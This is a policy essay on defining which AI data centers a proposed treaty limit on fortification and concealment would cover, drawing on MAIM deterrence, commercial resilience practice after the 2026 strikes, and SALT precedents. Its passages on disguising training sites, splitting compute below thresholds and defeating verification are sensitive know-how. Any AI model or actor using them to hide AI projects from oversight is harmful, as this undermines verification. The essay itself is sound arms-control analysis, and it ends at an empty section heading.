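# Defining which AI facilities a treaty limit on hardening and concealment would cover

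## What the limit would restrict and why its coverage matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train and run their largest models in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Some strategists regard the most powerful of these sites as a matter of national security and propose that rival states agree not to fortify or hide them. Each state would leave its own AI project open to attack so that the others need not fear a sudden lead they could not stop. Such an agreement needs a coverage clause that defines which facilities the limit applies to. Nobody appears to have published one, so a drafter has to borrow most of the criteria from proposed caps on AI training, reporting rules, export controls and older arms control treaties.

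### The case for leaving sites exposed

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets out the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state, and that a state that built it and lost control could endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and MAIM is the resulting standoff. *Refining MAIM*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines deterrence as attaching a penalty to an action to make it less attractive, and in MAIM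 that penalty is sabotage.

The threats escalate from spying to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then to open cyberattacks on a data center or its power plant, then to missile attacks, and finally to threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI. Reinforcing a facility with concrete or building it deep underground helps mainly against missiles. Secrecy helps against almost all of the threats, because a state cannot hack or bomb a project it does not know about.

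Hendrycks and colleagues take the idea of limiting protection by agreement from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defenses against each other's missiles. A side that could shield itself from retaliation might see an advantage in striking first, so both agreed to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar "formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications" for AI projects.

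The paper argues that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, so a state seeking a monopoly might fortify its data center by building it underground. It estimates that construction would take up to three to five times as long as for a standard data center, adding several years, and that total spending would be several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, adding ten times as many chips later would be close to impossible, and rivals could sabotage the site during the long construction. The paper gives no source or worked estimate for the time and cost figures, so they rest only on the authors' judgment. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) repeats the general point without the numbers, saying that the leading sites are too large and give off too much heat to go underground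 easily.

The paper argues that a ban on burial is useful even if burial is that unattractive, because rumors of hardening can by themselves make a rival fear the worst. Although the paper does not say so, this makes reassurance the limit's main purpose, and the limit can reassure only if it is drafted so that outsiders can tell whether a given excavation is a breach.

The phrase about "such fortifications" refers only to hardening. The case against concealment comes from another part of the paper, which recommends inspections and mutual observation in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. Hendrycks and Khoja address both hardening and concealment when they describe a framework that keeps rival projects visible and vulnerable. They add that the more minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaty.

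### Chips, clusters and the units that measure them

An AI chip is a processor suited to the arithmetic that AI models require. A cluster is a set of these chips networked so they can work on one task, and a data center may hold one cluster, several, or none. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, and a large training run can occupy a whole cluster for months. Inference runs the model to produce outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question. The same chips can usually do both.

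Engineers measure the total work in a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because chips differ, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a hidden training site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. At full speed, this site would perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or roughly 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in thirty days, though real training runs reach only part of that speed.

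A second way to measure a site is by how much electricity it draws. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts (70 million watts), not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

### Two demands that one clause must meet

Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to avoid sabotaging data centers that "merely run consumer-facing AI services", and want inspections to help states tell these apart from destabilizing projects. They present this as a rule for choosing targets, separately from the passage on fortification. But a treaty limit that follows their reasoning has to keep the dangerous sites exposed and leave the harmless ones alone, so the treaty has to define how they differ.

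The ABM Treaty is a poor guide to which AI facilities the limit should cover, because missile interceptors have no commercial counterpart and AI data centers do. The same building and chips could train a frontier model in March and run a shopping assistant in June. Ordinary operators also protect their buildings and keep backup sites for business reasons, so a thick wall is weak evidence of what a facility is for.

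The distinction between training and inference also does not separate dangerous activities from harmless ones. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They illustrate it with a single AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Running those copies is inference. If a state ran the copies at one site and trained the resulting models at another, a clause that covered only training sites could miss the copies that the limit exists to keep exposed.

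A coverage clause can cover too many sites or too few. If it covers too many, it restricts ordinary commercial sites that pose no strategic concern. Suppose it covers every large data center, including one where a bank keeps its payment records. The bank would no longer be allowed to put its backup servers in a reinforced basement, and a storm that the basement would have withstood could stop payments for a week. The bank's building would also belong to a class of sites that two governments have agreed to leave open to attack.

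Under-coverage leaves strategic sites outside the limit. Suppose the clause covers only facilities that a government declares to be military, and one state trains its most powerful model in a bunker registered to a cloud company. This civilian cover makes the bunker legal. The other state has kept its own sites in the open without getting the same openness in return, and when it finds the bunker, it has good reason to assume that its purpose is hostile.

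*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* ranks disguise as an ordinary industrial building as the option with the lowest barrier for a state that wants to hide a data center, followed by mines and excavated cavities, with the seabed far behind. Deliveries and staff movements at an industrial building look unremarkable, and its construction reveals little, though the finished site may be easier to detect than an underwater one. This casts doubt on the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues, made in a passage on chip smuggling, that satellite imagery can easily reveal undeclared data centers. If the ranking is right, the main concern is a data center in a plain industrial building, which a rule against bunkers would not cover. A drafter could widen the clause to include large industrial buildings, but it would then also cover many real warehouses.

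### What the critics' objections imply for coverage

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that states can watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. They can most readily observe computing power, chips and data centers, but he considers these unreliable signs of progress because new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data may matter as much. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a model that surprised senior US officials when a Chinese company released it in January 2025, having spent far less and used far less infrastructure than its American competitors. He also expects development to spread over many laboratories and worksites, and progress to come in bursts too quick for the proposed checks.

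Arnold describes two errors that resemble the two failures of coverage. In the first, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares sabotage, but China is only getting ready for a nationwide cloud service. In the second, US intelligence misses a powerful new architecture, and the United States fails to respond. Both are errors of intelligence rather than treaty wording, but a badly worded clause would make them more likely. For example, if a clause treated every large chip purchase as strategic, the cloud service would look like a violation as soon as the chips arrived.

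Arnold's objection weakens a coverage clause less than it weakens the threat of sabotage. A state deciding whether to attack must know how far its rival has got, but deciding whether a site may have a blast-proof roof requires knowing only what the site could be used for, and computing capacity is a fair guide to that. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power that went into a model and its scores on standard benchmarks, though this describes a broad trend across models and would not have predicted DeepSeek-R1. Arnold's argument does show that any fixed computing threshold will become outdated, because a cluster too small to matter when the treaty enters into force may be large enough a few years later.

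In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney challenge the threat of sabotage itself. They compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that most of the conditions that support nuclear deterrence are missing. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI development advances in small steps, none of which clearly warrants a forceful response. Sabotage may also fail because the victim can rebuild, move the training run to another facility, or spread it over several. The victim may also deter the attack. They point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

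The possibility of moving a training run makes the limit hard to draft. If a state can shift its work to a second site after losing the first, spare capacity protects that work much as a bunker would, and a clause that covers only the site in use would let the state harden the spare one. Covering every site that a state could readily use would close this gap, but it would also include large commercial clouds. Wildeford and Delaney mention that states might agree to make their AI development infrastructure more specialized, which would ease the problem by making those sites easier to tell from commercial ones. They do not say how states would do this, and companies that want to switch their chips between training and serving customers would presumably resist.

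The limit is pointless if the threat of sabotage does not deter, because states would be giving up protection to preserve that threat. Wildeford and Delaney sketch the opposite course for the United States: harden its AI development, conceal the state of that development, and promise massive retaliation for any attack. A treaty clause about buildings could not restrict that promise. A reply posted beneath their essay, by someone writing as one of the proposal's authors, calls the promise of retaliation "effective hardening" and considers it plausible, though destabilizing.

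Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about missing red lines by arguing that deterrence can tolerate vagueness. They argue that nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has wanted to find out. Laws that use words like "reasonable" still constrain people, while tax law, which relies on exact rules, is fragile. The comparison with tax law is apt for a coverage clause, because exact thresholds invite structuring, the splitting of computing capacity into pieces that each fall below the line. The rest of the argument applies less well. A coverage clause probably has to be more precise than a red line, because a company needs to know how thick a wall it may build before construction starts, whereas a general can live with uncertainty about what would provoke an attack.

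### What governments have agreed so far

In public accounts up to late November 2026, no government had proposed a limit on hardening or hiding AI facilities, or said it was negotiating one. The nearest diplomacy is between the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The Trump administration now calls the technology "super intelligence".

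The agenda has stayed narrow since. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgment in command. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails", but *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) gives no detail of what they would be. None of these accounts discusses where states build data centers or how they protect them.

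Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the prospects for anything as intrusive as a limit on facilities look poor. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

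*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers outside government, would gather every cluster above a small size, and the vast majority of AI chips, into monitored facilities. Its drafters considered requiring these facilities to be located away from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for large data centers, but decided against it, partly because ordinary data centers are already near cities. They note that other agreements might treat AI data centers as military facilities. The draft has to define a cluster, but it offers no wording for distinguishing commercial clusters from strategic ones because it covers both.

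## What ordinary commercial data centers already harden, duplicate and conceal

A drafter who wants to restrict fortified and hidden AI sites without burdening banks and cloud companies must first find out how much protection is normal. Commercial operators install spare generators, keep second sites in other cities, put servers in old mines and decline to name their tenants. A limit that ignored these practices would put ordinary companies in breach the day it took effect. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1970s, when they banned deliberate concealment of missiles but exempted each side's existing construction practices. Commercial practice is a less stable baseline today, because drones and missiles hit data centers in at least four countries in 2026 and some operators and governments now want to build differently.

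### Spare equipment and spare sites

Most of the protection in an ordinary data center guards against breakdowns. The Uptime Institute, an industry body that certifies data centers, grades them in four tiers. A Tier I site has a single path for power and cooling, and Tier II adds spare components such as an extra generator or chiller. At a Tier III site, staff can take any piece of power or cooling equipment out of service without shutting down the computers. A Tier IV site keeps running through any single equipment failure, which requires duplicate systems in physically separate compartments. The European standard EN 50600 has four similar availability classes.

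This redundancy gives some protection against sabotage. An attack that destroyed one of two separate generator halls could leave the computers running, and generators of any kind weaken the threat of an attack on a site's power plant, a step in Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder of escalation. But redundancy is a poor sign of strategic purpose. A payment processor loses business with every minute of downtime, whereas a company training a model can save its progress at intervals and restart from the last saved copy. The payment processor may well have the more redundant building, and would then be covered before the AI company by a clause that counted backup generators as hardening.

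Cloud companies also spread their work over several buildings. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides its network into regions and each region into Availability Zones, which are data centers or groups of data centers with their own power and network connections. Amazon says the zones in a region are within 100 kilometers of one another, close enough to keep copies of data synchronized. The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* says Amazon uses the zones to move data during floods and earthquakes, and points out that laws requiring data to stay inside a country limit how far the data can be moved.

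In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Nearly 60 AWS services went down, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*, and the company advised customers to move to other regions. Mint's *Decoded* reports that by September, AWS had concluded that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, but most of its customers were operating again in other regions. Spreading data centers across zones in one country protects better against a flood than against an air campaign, because an attacker can reach several zones on the same day.

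MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting provider, lost its Kyiv data center to a Russian attack on September 23. Only about one customer in 20 suffered, because the company had reserved enough capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to replace its Ukrainian equipment, according to Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*, the Ukrainian version of a Scientific American article. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) quotes Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, recommending copies in other regions as the cheapest way to protect data, even though transfers between regions cost more than transfers within one.

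Companies with ordinary commercial data centers mostly duplicate data and enough ordinary servers to resume using it. An AI company can likewise copy a trained model to another city at little cost, and no rule about buildings would stop it. A second cluster able to take over an interrupted training run costs far more, so few companies would keep one idle as a backup. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* prices a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi at $30 billion, and The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* cites an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt.

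A drafter can therefore exempt backup data and consider only spare AI chips. Commercial clusters that could take over a training run after an attack elsewhere would still be a problem.

### Where the law requires a distant backup

The law requires some companies to keep a second site. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, central securities depositories, the institutions that record who owns shares and bonds, must maintain a secondary processing site. It must be far enough from the first to have a different risk profile, so that one event does not disable both. Most other firms under the act must keep spare computing capacity, but the act does not specify how far away it must be.

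The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation SCI requires stock exchanges and clearing agencies to keep geographically diverse backups. They must design these backups to restore critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption and resume trading by the next business day.

If a treaty forbade states to disperse computing capacity to help it survive an attack, an American exchange would face one rule requiring a distant backup site and another prohibiting it. The exchange could say the site was meant for hurricanes rather than missiles, but it would help against both, and an inspector could not verify the exchange's motive. Limiting the ban to AI chips would remove most of the conflict for now, since exchanges need few of them to record trades. The conflict would return if financial firms ran essential services on AI and had to back those up too.

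Some laws require a company to keep its data inside one country. If the company must also keep a distant copy, it has to build both sites in that country, which a rival may read as dispersal in preparation for war. The UAE's rules are normally strict, but The Wall Street Journal reports that it let some organizations move data abroad while Amazon worked on the damaged sites.

### Walls, mines and bunkers

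Physical protection at data centers is usually meant to stop intruders and bombers on the ground. John Bekisz, who advises data center operators at the security consultancy Guidepost, described it to Jones as blast-proof windows, doors that resist forced entry, cameras, fences and vehicle barriers. Operators worry about car bombs and smuggled explosives, and Bekisz said protection from missiles "has not been the top priority." Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, similarly observes in Stokel-Walker's article that most of the industry's security standards deal with restricting physical access.

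Bekisz's list gives the drafter a usable baseline for hardening, at least for the period before 2026. A window built to withstand a car bomb may also help against a drone that explodes nearby. But nothing on the list would stop a direct hit from a ballistic missile, and a treaty could permit all of it without weakening the threat of attack that the limit is meant to preserve.

Underground sites are harder to classify. Reuters notes that companies have built data centers inside disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe. Iron Mountain, a records storage company, offers hardened colocation in a former limestone mine in Boyers, Pennsylvania, renting protected space to tenants who bring their own equipment. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof runs a data center called Pionen in an old civil defense shelter under Stockholm, and the Chinese internet company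 Tencent has one in tunnels through a hill in Guizhou province.

Larry Hall, whose Kansas company Survival Condo sells bunker space, told Jones that a new nuclear-hardened underground data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice the price of building above ground. He expects construction to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. At his price, a bunker the size of an average data center would cost about $200 million before power, cooling and servers, but most of his clients want something smaller. The cheapest site his firm has priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker, at $45 million.

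Hall has a commercial interest in these numbers, and they describe buildings far smaller than the AI sites that Hendrycks and colleagues estimate would cost several hundred billion dollars to bury. But they do show that ordinary customers can buy an underground server room, though Jones reports that few data center companies have gone underground. A treaty that exempted anything commercial operators already do would have to exempt burial, and a state could then put its largest training cluster in a mine and cite the small sites as precedent. The baseline would therefore have to record the size of existing underground sites as well as their existence.

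### How attacks are changing what counts as normal

Since the strikes in the Gulf, planners there have begun planning for data centers to survive air attack. Six people told Reuters in September 2026 that the UAE was revising its plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest such projects outside the United States. The original plan put everything on one ten-square-mile site, but the revised plan would probably spread most of the project across a network of sites around the country. Officials were considering putting some of these sites underground, and those holding the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

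This plan, for a project that its owners present as commercial infrastructure, includes almost every measure that a limit on hardening would forbid. The plan may still change. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a decision, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

Russia has gone further on paper. Between October 8 and 18, Ukrainian drones struck three data centers belonging to the internet company Yandex, one belonging to the social media company VK, and one that the bank Sberbank was building. A week later the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the Digital Development Ministry had written protection guidelines for data centers. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*, the ministry sorts sites into three tiers by the damage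 that their loss would do:

- strategic sites whose loss could disrupt key functions of the state for an hour or more
- sites behind regionally or economically important systems, where an outage could last four hours or more
- corporate data centers whose loss would have no wider consequences for the state

The ministry wants operators of existing sites to make them less visible from the air and to add reinforced structures, electronic warfare equipment and drone defenses. Cybernews' *Russian data centers seek cover from Ukraine’s drones* reports that new sites should protect their server halls, cooling and power supply against shock waves and shrapnel. The ministry's standards distinguish underground sites from those on the surface. Cybernews reports that service prices are expected to rise about 10 percent on top of inflation. If that estimate is right, cost alone will not stop operators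 from complying. ServerNews' *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (2026) reports that the Russian telecommunications operator Rostelecom is considering underground data centers and expects the mining company Nornickel to take part.

It is less clear that commercial customers are asking for bunkers. The evidence for a change in building practice comes mainly from governments, state-backed projects and one bunker vendor, and none of it includes sales or occupancy figures for hardened space. AWS customers are known to have moved to other regions after the strikes. Bekisz expects governments to become more involved, with minimum security standards and audits. If he is right, many operators will harden their buildings because regulators require it.

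The Yandex strikes also show that labeling a data center commercial does little to settle whether the treaty limit should cover it. The strikes interrupted email, payments and navigation, and the affected facilities housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, an older generation of AI processor, according to Mint. A rule that let Yandex shield its payment servers from drones would in practice let it shield the supercomputers too.

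All this makes "current practice" a standard that changes over time. Suppose a treaty permits whatever protection is customary for commercial data centers. A war leads some operators to add reinforced roofs, a ministry recommends them, and insurers and customers come to expect them. A few years later reinforced roofs are customary, so the treaty permits them at every site, including those where states train their most powerful models, even though nobody has violated it. A government that wants a hardened AI program can also speed this up by writing protective building codes for the whole industry, which the industry's customers would pay for.

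A small tolerance makes the drift faster if the drafter measures it from the latest buildings. A rule that let each new generation of sites be 5 percent stronger than the last would allow an increase of about 63 percent after ten generations (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Measuring from a fixed date would limit the total increase to 5 percent.

### Secrecy for business reasons

Companies also conceal much about their data centers without any military motive. Developers often buy land through project companies whose names don't reveal the eventual user, and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Colocation operators rarely publish full lists of their tenants. These practices keep land prices down, protect customers from thieves and hackers, and make it harder for competitors to estimate future capacity. They mostly hide who uses a building and what for, since satellites can photograph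 the building itself.

The usual commercial discretion about location apparently did not hide the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, from a hostile state. Its location was not public knowledge, but in April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purporting to show it. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

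The site's tenant is less certain than its location. American and Emirati officials had announced that OpenAI would be the first tenant, but The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the company had not signed a lease. A treaty that covered sites according to who trains models there would depend on private contracts, which the other state cannot see and which may change several times before a building opens.

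If concealment includes hiding what a facility does, an ordinary confidentiality agreement counts as concealment. A ban without exceptions would then make a routine property deal a treaty violation. Exempting all commercial confidentiality would be just as bad, because a government could then use confidentiality agreements to pass off a strategic site as a civilian one.

The attacks have also made it harder to distinguish ordinary commercial security from the physical concealment a treaty would limit. Peter Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, suggests in Stokel-Walker's article that operators can hang nets or screens to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. These may also block the view of satellites used to check compliance with a treaty.

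### How the SALT agreements handled concealment

In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced the ABM Treaty and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. Each side checked the other's compliance by national technical means, meaning its own satellites and other remote monitoring. Hiding missile silos would have defeated these checks, so Article V of the Interim Agreement, reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), prohibits deliberate concealment measures that impede verification. It exempts "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices." The ABM Treaty has the same ban and exemption.

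The two governments soon disagreed about what the exemption left unsettled. A State Department report of July 1979, printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), gives the American account of a dispute over shelters that protected crews and equipment from the weather at Minuteman missile silos. From 1962 to 1972 these shelters covered either 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973, a year after the agreement, crews who were modernizing and hardening the silos began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Four to twelve silos had one at any given time, for ten days to four weeks depending on the weather.

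The Soviet Union called the use of these shelters deliberate concealment and demanded that it stop. The United States replied that the shelters only kept out the weather. In early 1977 it reduced their size by almost half, but they were still about twice as large as the biggest shelter used before 1973. The Soviet Union objected that the smaller shelters also hindered its monitoring. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979.

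In early 1977, American intelligence saw a large net over a test silo that Soviet crews were converting. This time the United States complained, arguing that the net could hide an increase in the silo's dimensions, which the Interim Agreement restricted. The Soviet Union denied that the agreement applied, but later removed the net.

Both disputes were about the purpose of the covers. If a treaty bans only deliberate concealment, a state can say, often truthfully, that it put up a cover for another reason, such as keeping rain out of open silos or protecting generators from drones. Anyone who adopts the SALT wording for data centers should expect states to explain every net and roof this way.

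The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II), signed in June 1979, kept the general ban and the exemption for current practices. A separate understanding prohibited shelters over intercontinental missile silos if they impeded verification. It omitted the word "deliberate," so neither side could justify such a shelter as protection from bad weather. The two sides could still have argued over whether a particular shelter impeded verification, but the rule never became binding law because the United States did not ratify the treaty.

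SALT II also has a rule on secrecy that suits commercial confidentiality better than a general ban on secrecy would. Missiles under test send measurements to the ground by radio, and the treaty lets each side encrypt them except where encryption impedes verification of compliance. A data center clause could similarly let operators keep their customer lists, prices and designs secret, but require them to disclose the facts that determine whether the limit covers a site. The clause would need to name those facts in advance, because a rival that could demand anything relevant to verification would soon ask for trade secrets.

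The SALT ban on concealment applied only to measures that interfered with checking the treaty's other limits, on the number and size of missiles and launchers. If an AI treaty restricted hardening and copied the SALT wording, states would have to leave the thickness of a roof visible, but they could hide which models they trained under it. A drafter who wants rivals to know what a site is for would have to add a separate obligation to disclose it.

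### Banning listed measures or banning excess

A limit on protection can list the measures it prohibits, or it can prohibit whatever goes beyond normal commercial practice. A list is easier to obey, because a company can check its plans against it before construction starts. The list might prohibit missile interceptors, burial below a given depth, and covers that block the view from above. But builders can substitute something the list leaves out, such as a hardened spare site above ground instead of a bunker. The list would also apply to a bank's basement data center as strictly as to a training cluster, unless the coverage clause excludes the bank.

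A ban on hardening and concealment beyond normal commercial practice can cover measures that nobody thought to list. But both states must then agree on what is normal, and much of the evidence is inside buildings, hidden from satellites. They must also agree on whose practice counts. Operators in Kyiv or Abu Dhabi have good reason to protect their data centers against drones, while an operator in Iowa probably does not. A single worldwide baseline that included the wartime sites would let the Iowa operator build the same protections. A separate baseline for each country would favor the state whose data centers were already the most fortified.

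SALT II combined the two approaches, and its fixed dates are the most useful parts for this purpose. It allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile, and a missile counted as new if its length, diameter or weight differed by more than 5 percent from those of missiles tested by May 1, 1979. It also limited growth in a silo's internal volume to 32 percent above the original, measured as of May 26, 1972, or the day the silo became operational if that was later. If only one dimension changed, this allowed about 15 percent more diameter or 32 percent more depth. The two governments also recorded how many weapons each had on November 1, 1978, including 1,054 American and 1,398 Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles.

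An AI treaty could follow the same method by attaching an inventory of existing sites that records the depth, roof construction and air defenses of each on an agreed date. New construction could exceed the levels in the inventory only by a stated margin. SALT II also contains a looser standard, defining a "normal construction schedule" as one consistent with each side's past or present practices. That wording sets no date for "present", so in a rule about protecting data centers it would allow the gradual increase in protection that the attacks of 2026 have started.

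A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it can become outdated as threats change. If the parties had set the baseline at commercial practice in January 2026, an operator in the Gulf could not now shield its generators from drones without breaking the treaty. The SALT parties sent questions of this kind to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met in private, heard complaints about compliance and could consider amendments. A similar commission could raise the baseline by agreement, perhaps permitting screens around generators while keeping roofs visible. The shelter dispute suggests it would work slowly, and either side could refuse a change that commercial operators urgently needed.

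Air defense is the safest measure for a treaty drafter to list as restricted. Stokel-Walker notes that aviation law generally forbids jamming or shooting down drones without official permission, so a data center with interceptors usually has them because a government allowed or supplied them. Banning interceptors at covered sites would have little effect on ordinary companies in peacetime. Nets, reinforced roofs and underground rooms already have commercial users, so a list that included them would need a size limit or an exemption for sites of no strategic concern.

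## Deciding what counts as one facility

A size limit would let a treaty restrict a training cluster in a mine without restricting a bank's reinforced basement. But the treaty also has to define what counts as one facility, and that definition can matter more than the number chosen as the limit. Suppose a treaty covers any facility with more than 50,000 H100-equivalents (an illustrative figure), and a company has 20,000 in each of three neighboring buildings on a fenced site. The treaty covers the site if everything inside the fence counts as one facility, because the total is 60,000. If each building counts separately, none is covered, and the company may put all three under concrete.

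Thresholds on electricity or the size of a training run have the same problem. If a site does a twentieth of a run, its operator can truthfully report only a twentieth of the run's FLOP.

### Five possible units

The smallest unit a treaty could count as one facility is a single room, or a cluster that fits inside one. This definition suits colocation, where a tenant training AI models may share a building with a payroll company, because the clause can cover the first tenant without affecting the second. But a builder can get under a room-based threshold by adding an interior wall that no satellite would see. Reinforcing a building also protects every room in it, so a drafter who counts chips by the room must still decide how much of the building the limit on hardening covers.

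Two governments will rarely disagree about where a building ends, because it has an address and a visible outline. But a clause that counted each building separately could miss some of the largest AI projects, because operators often spread a large site across several buildings joined by optical fiber, for ordinary engineering reasons. Such a clause would also cover a payroll company that shares a building with an AI tenant.

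A campus, meaning the buildings on one tract of land under common management, is closer to the way companies announce their projects. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* uses a similar unit, defining a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. A treaty would have to say how far apart two plots can be before they count as two campuses, and builders would plan around that distance. Some builders would fall outside the clause without intending to. If the UAE spreads its Abu Dhabi campus over sites around the country, as its planners are considering, a campus-based clause would stop covering any site below the threshold.

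Counting linked campuses as one facility would keep a project spread across them subject to the limit, but the link is hard to prove. Fiber runs underground, satellite images don't show how much data it carries, and an operator can add capacity by installing new equipment at either end. Ordinary cloud companies also connect their data centers across regions to copy customers' data, so a loose test would count all of a company's data centers as one facility.

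The broadest definition counts everything one operator controls as a single facility. An accountant could apply it without knowing anything about networks, and it would prevent a company from staying under the threshold by splitting its chips among many sites. A government could still do so by splitting them among many companies, since project companies can conceal the real user. The definition also covers far too much, because every large cloud company would exceed the threshold, and a few hundred chips used to answer customers' questions in a provincial city would fall under the same rule as the company's main training site.

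### Two published definitions

A US reporting rule and a draft treaty each define a computing cluster. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make owners of large clusters report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The order gave a definition to use until the department wrote its own (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump has since revoked the order, and a later order told officials to review everything done under Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2025).

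MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines a "covered chip cluster" for its monitoring rules. Both texts measure network speed in gigabits (billions of bits) per second, or Gbit/s.

| | Executive Order 14110 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Location | "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | Being in one place is sufficient to link chips, but not necessary |
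| Network | Machines "transitively connected" at over 100 Gbit/s | Over 25 Gbit/s in total between separate servers, or "networked to perform workloads together" |
| Size | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 16 H100-equivalents, by speed or by memory |
| How the tests combine | A cluster must meet all three | Location or either network test links the chips, and the linked set must then exceed the size limit |

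"Transitively connected" means that if machine A connects to B and B connects to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster. This stops an owner from splitting a cluster on paper by removing a few direct cables. But the rule applies only within a single "datacenter," and the clause does not define whether that is a building or a campus. Two data centers on opposite sides of a city would count as two clusters, however much fiber joined them.

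The MIRI draft can count sites in different cities as one facility because it joins its tests with "or," so a fast enough link between them is sufficient. It sets the threshold at 25 Gbit/s, above the speed of internet connections outside data centers, so that ordinary people would not cross it by accident. The exact threshold matters little, because three standard eight-chip servers in one building already exceed the draft's size limit, and almost any site worth hiding would therefore qualify without a link to another.

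Raising the size limit to 50,000 while keeping this wording would make most difficult cases depend on the network tests, which are too vague for that. The draft adds up the bandwidth between servers but does not specify whether connections inside each site count in deciding whether two sites form one cluster. If those connections count, any two large sites pass the test together, even if only a telephone line connects them. The phrase about performing workloads together could mean that the sites do so now or that they are able to. A hardening limit needs the second meaning, because a state could fortify two unconnected sites and link them later.

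### How companies train one model at several sites

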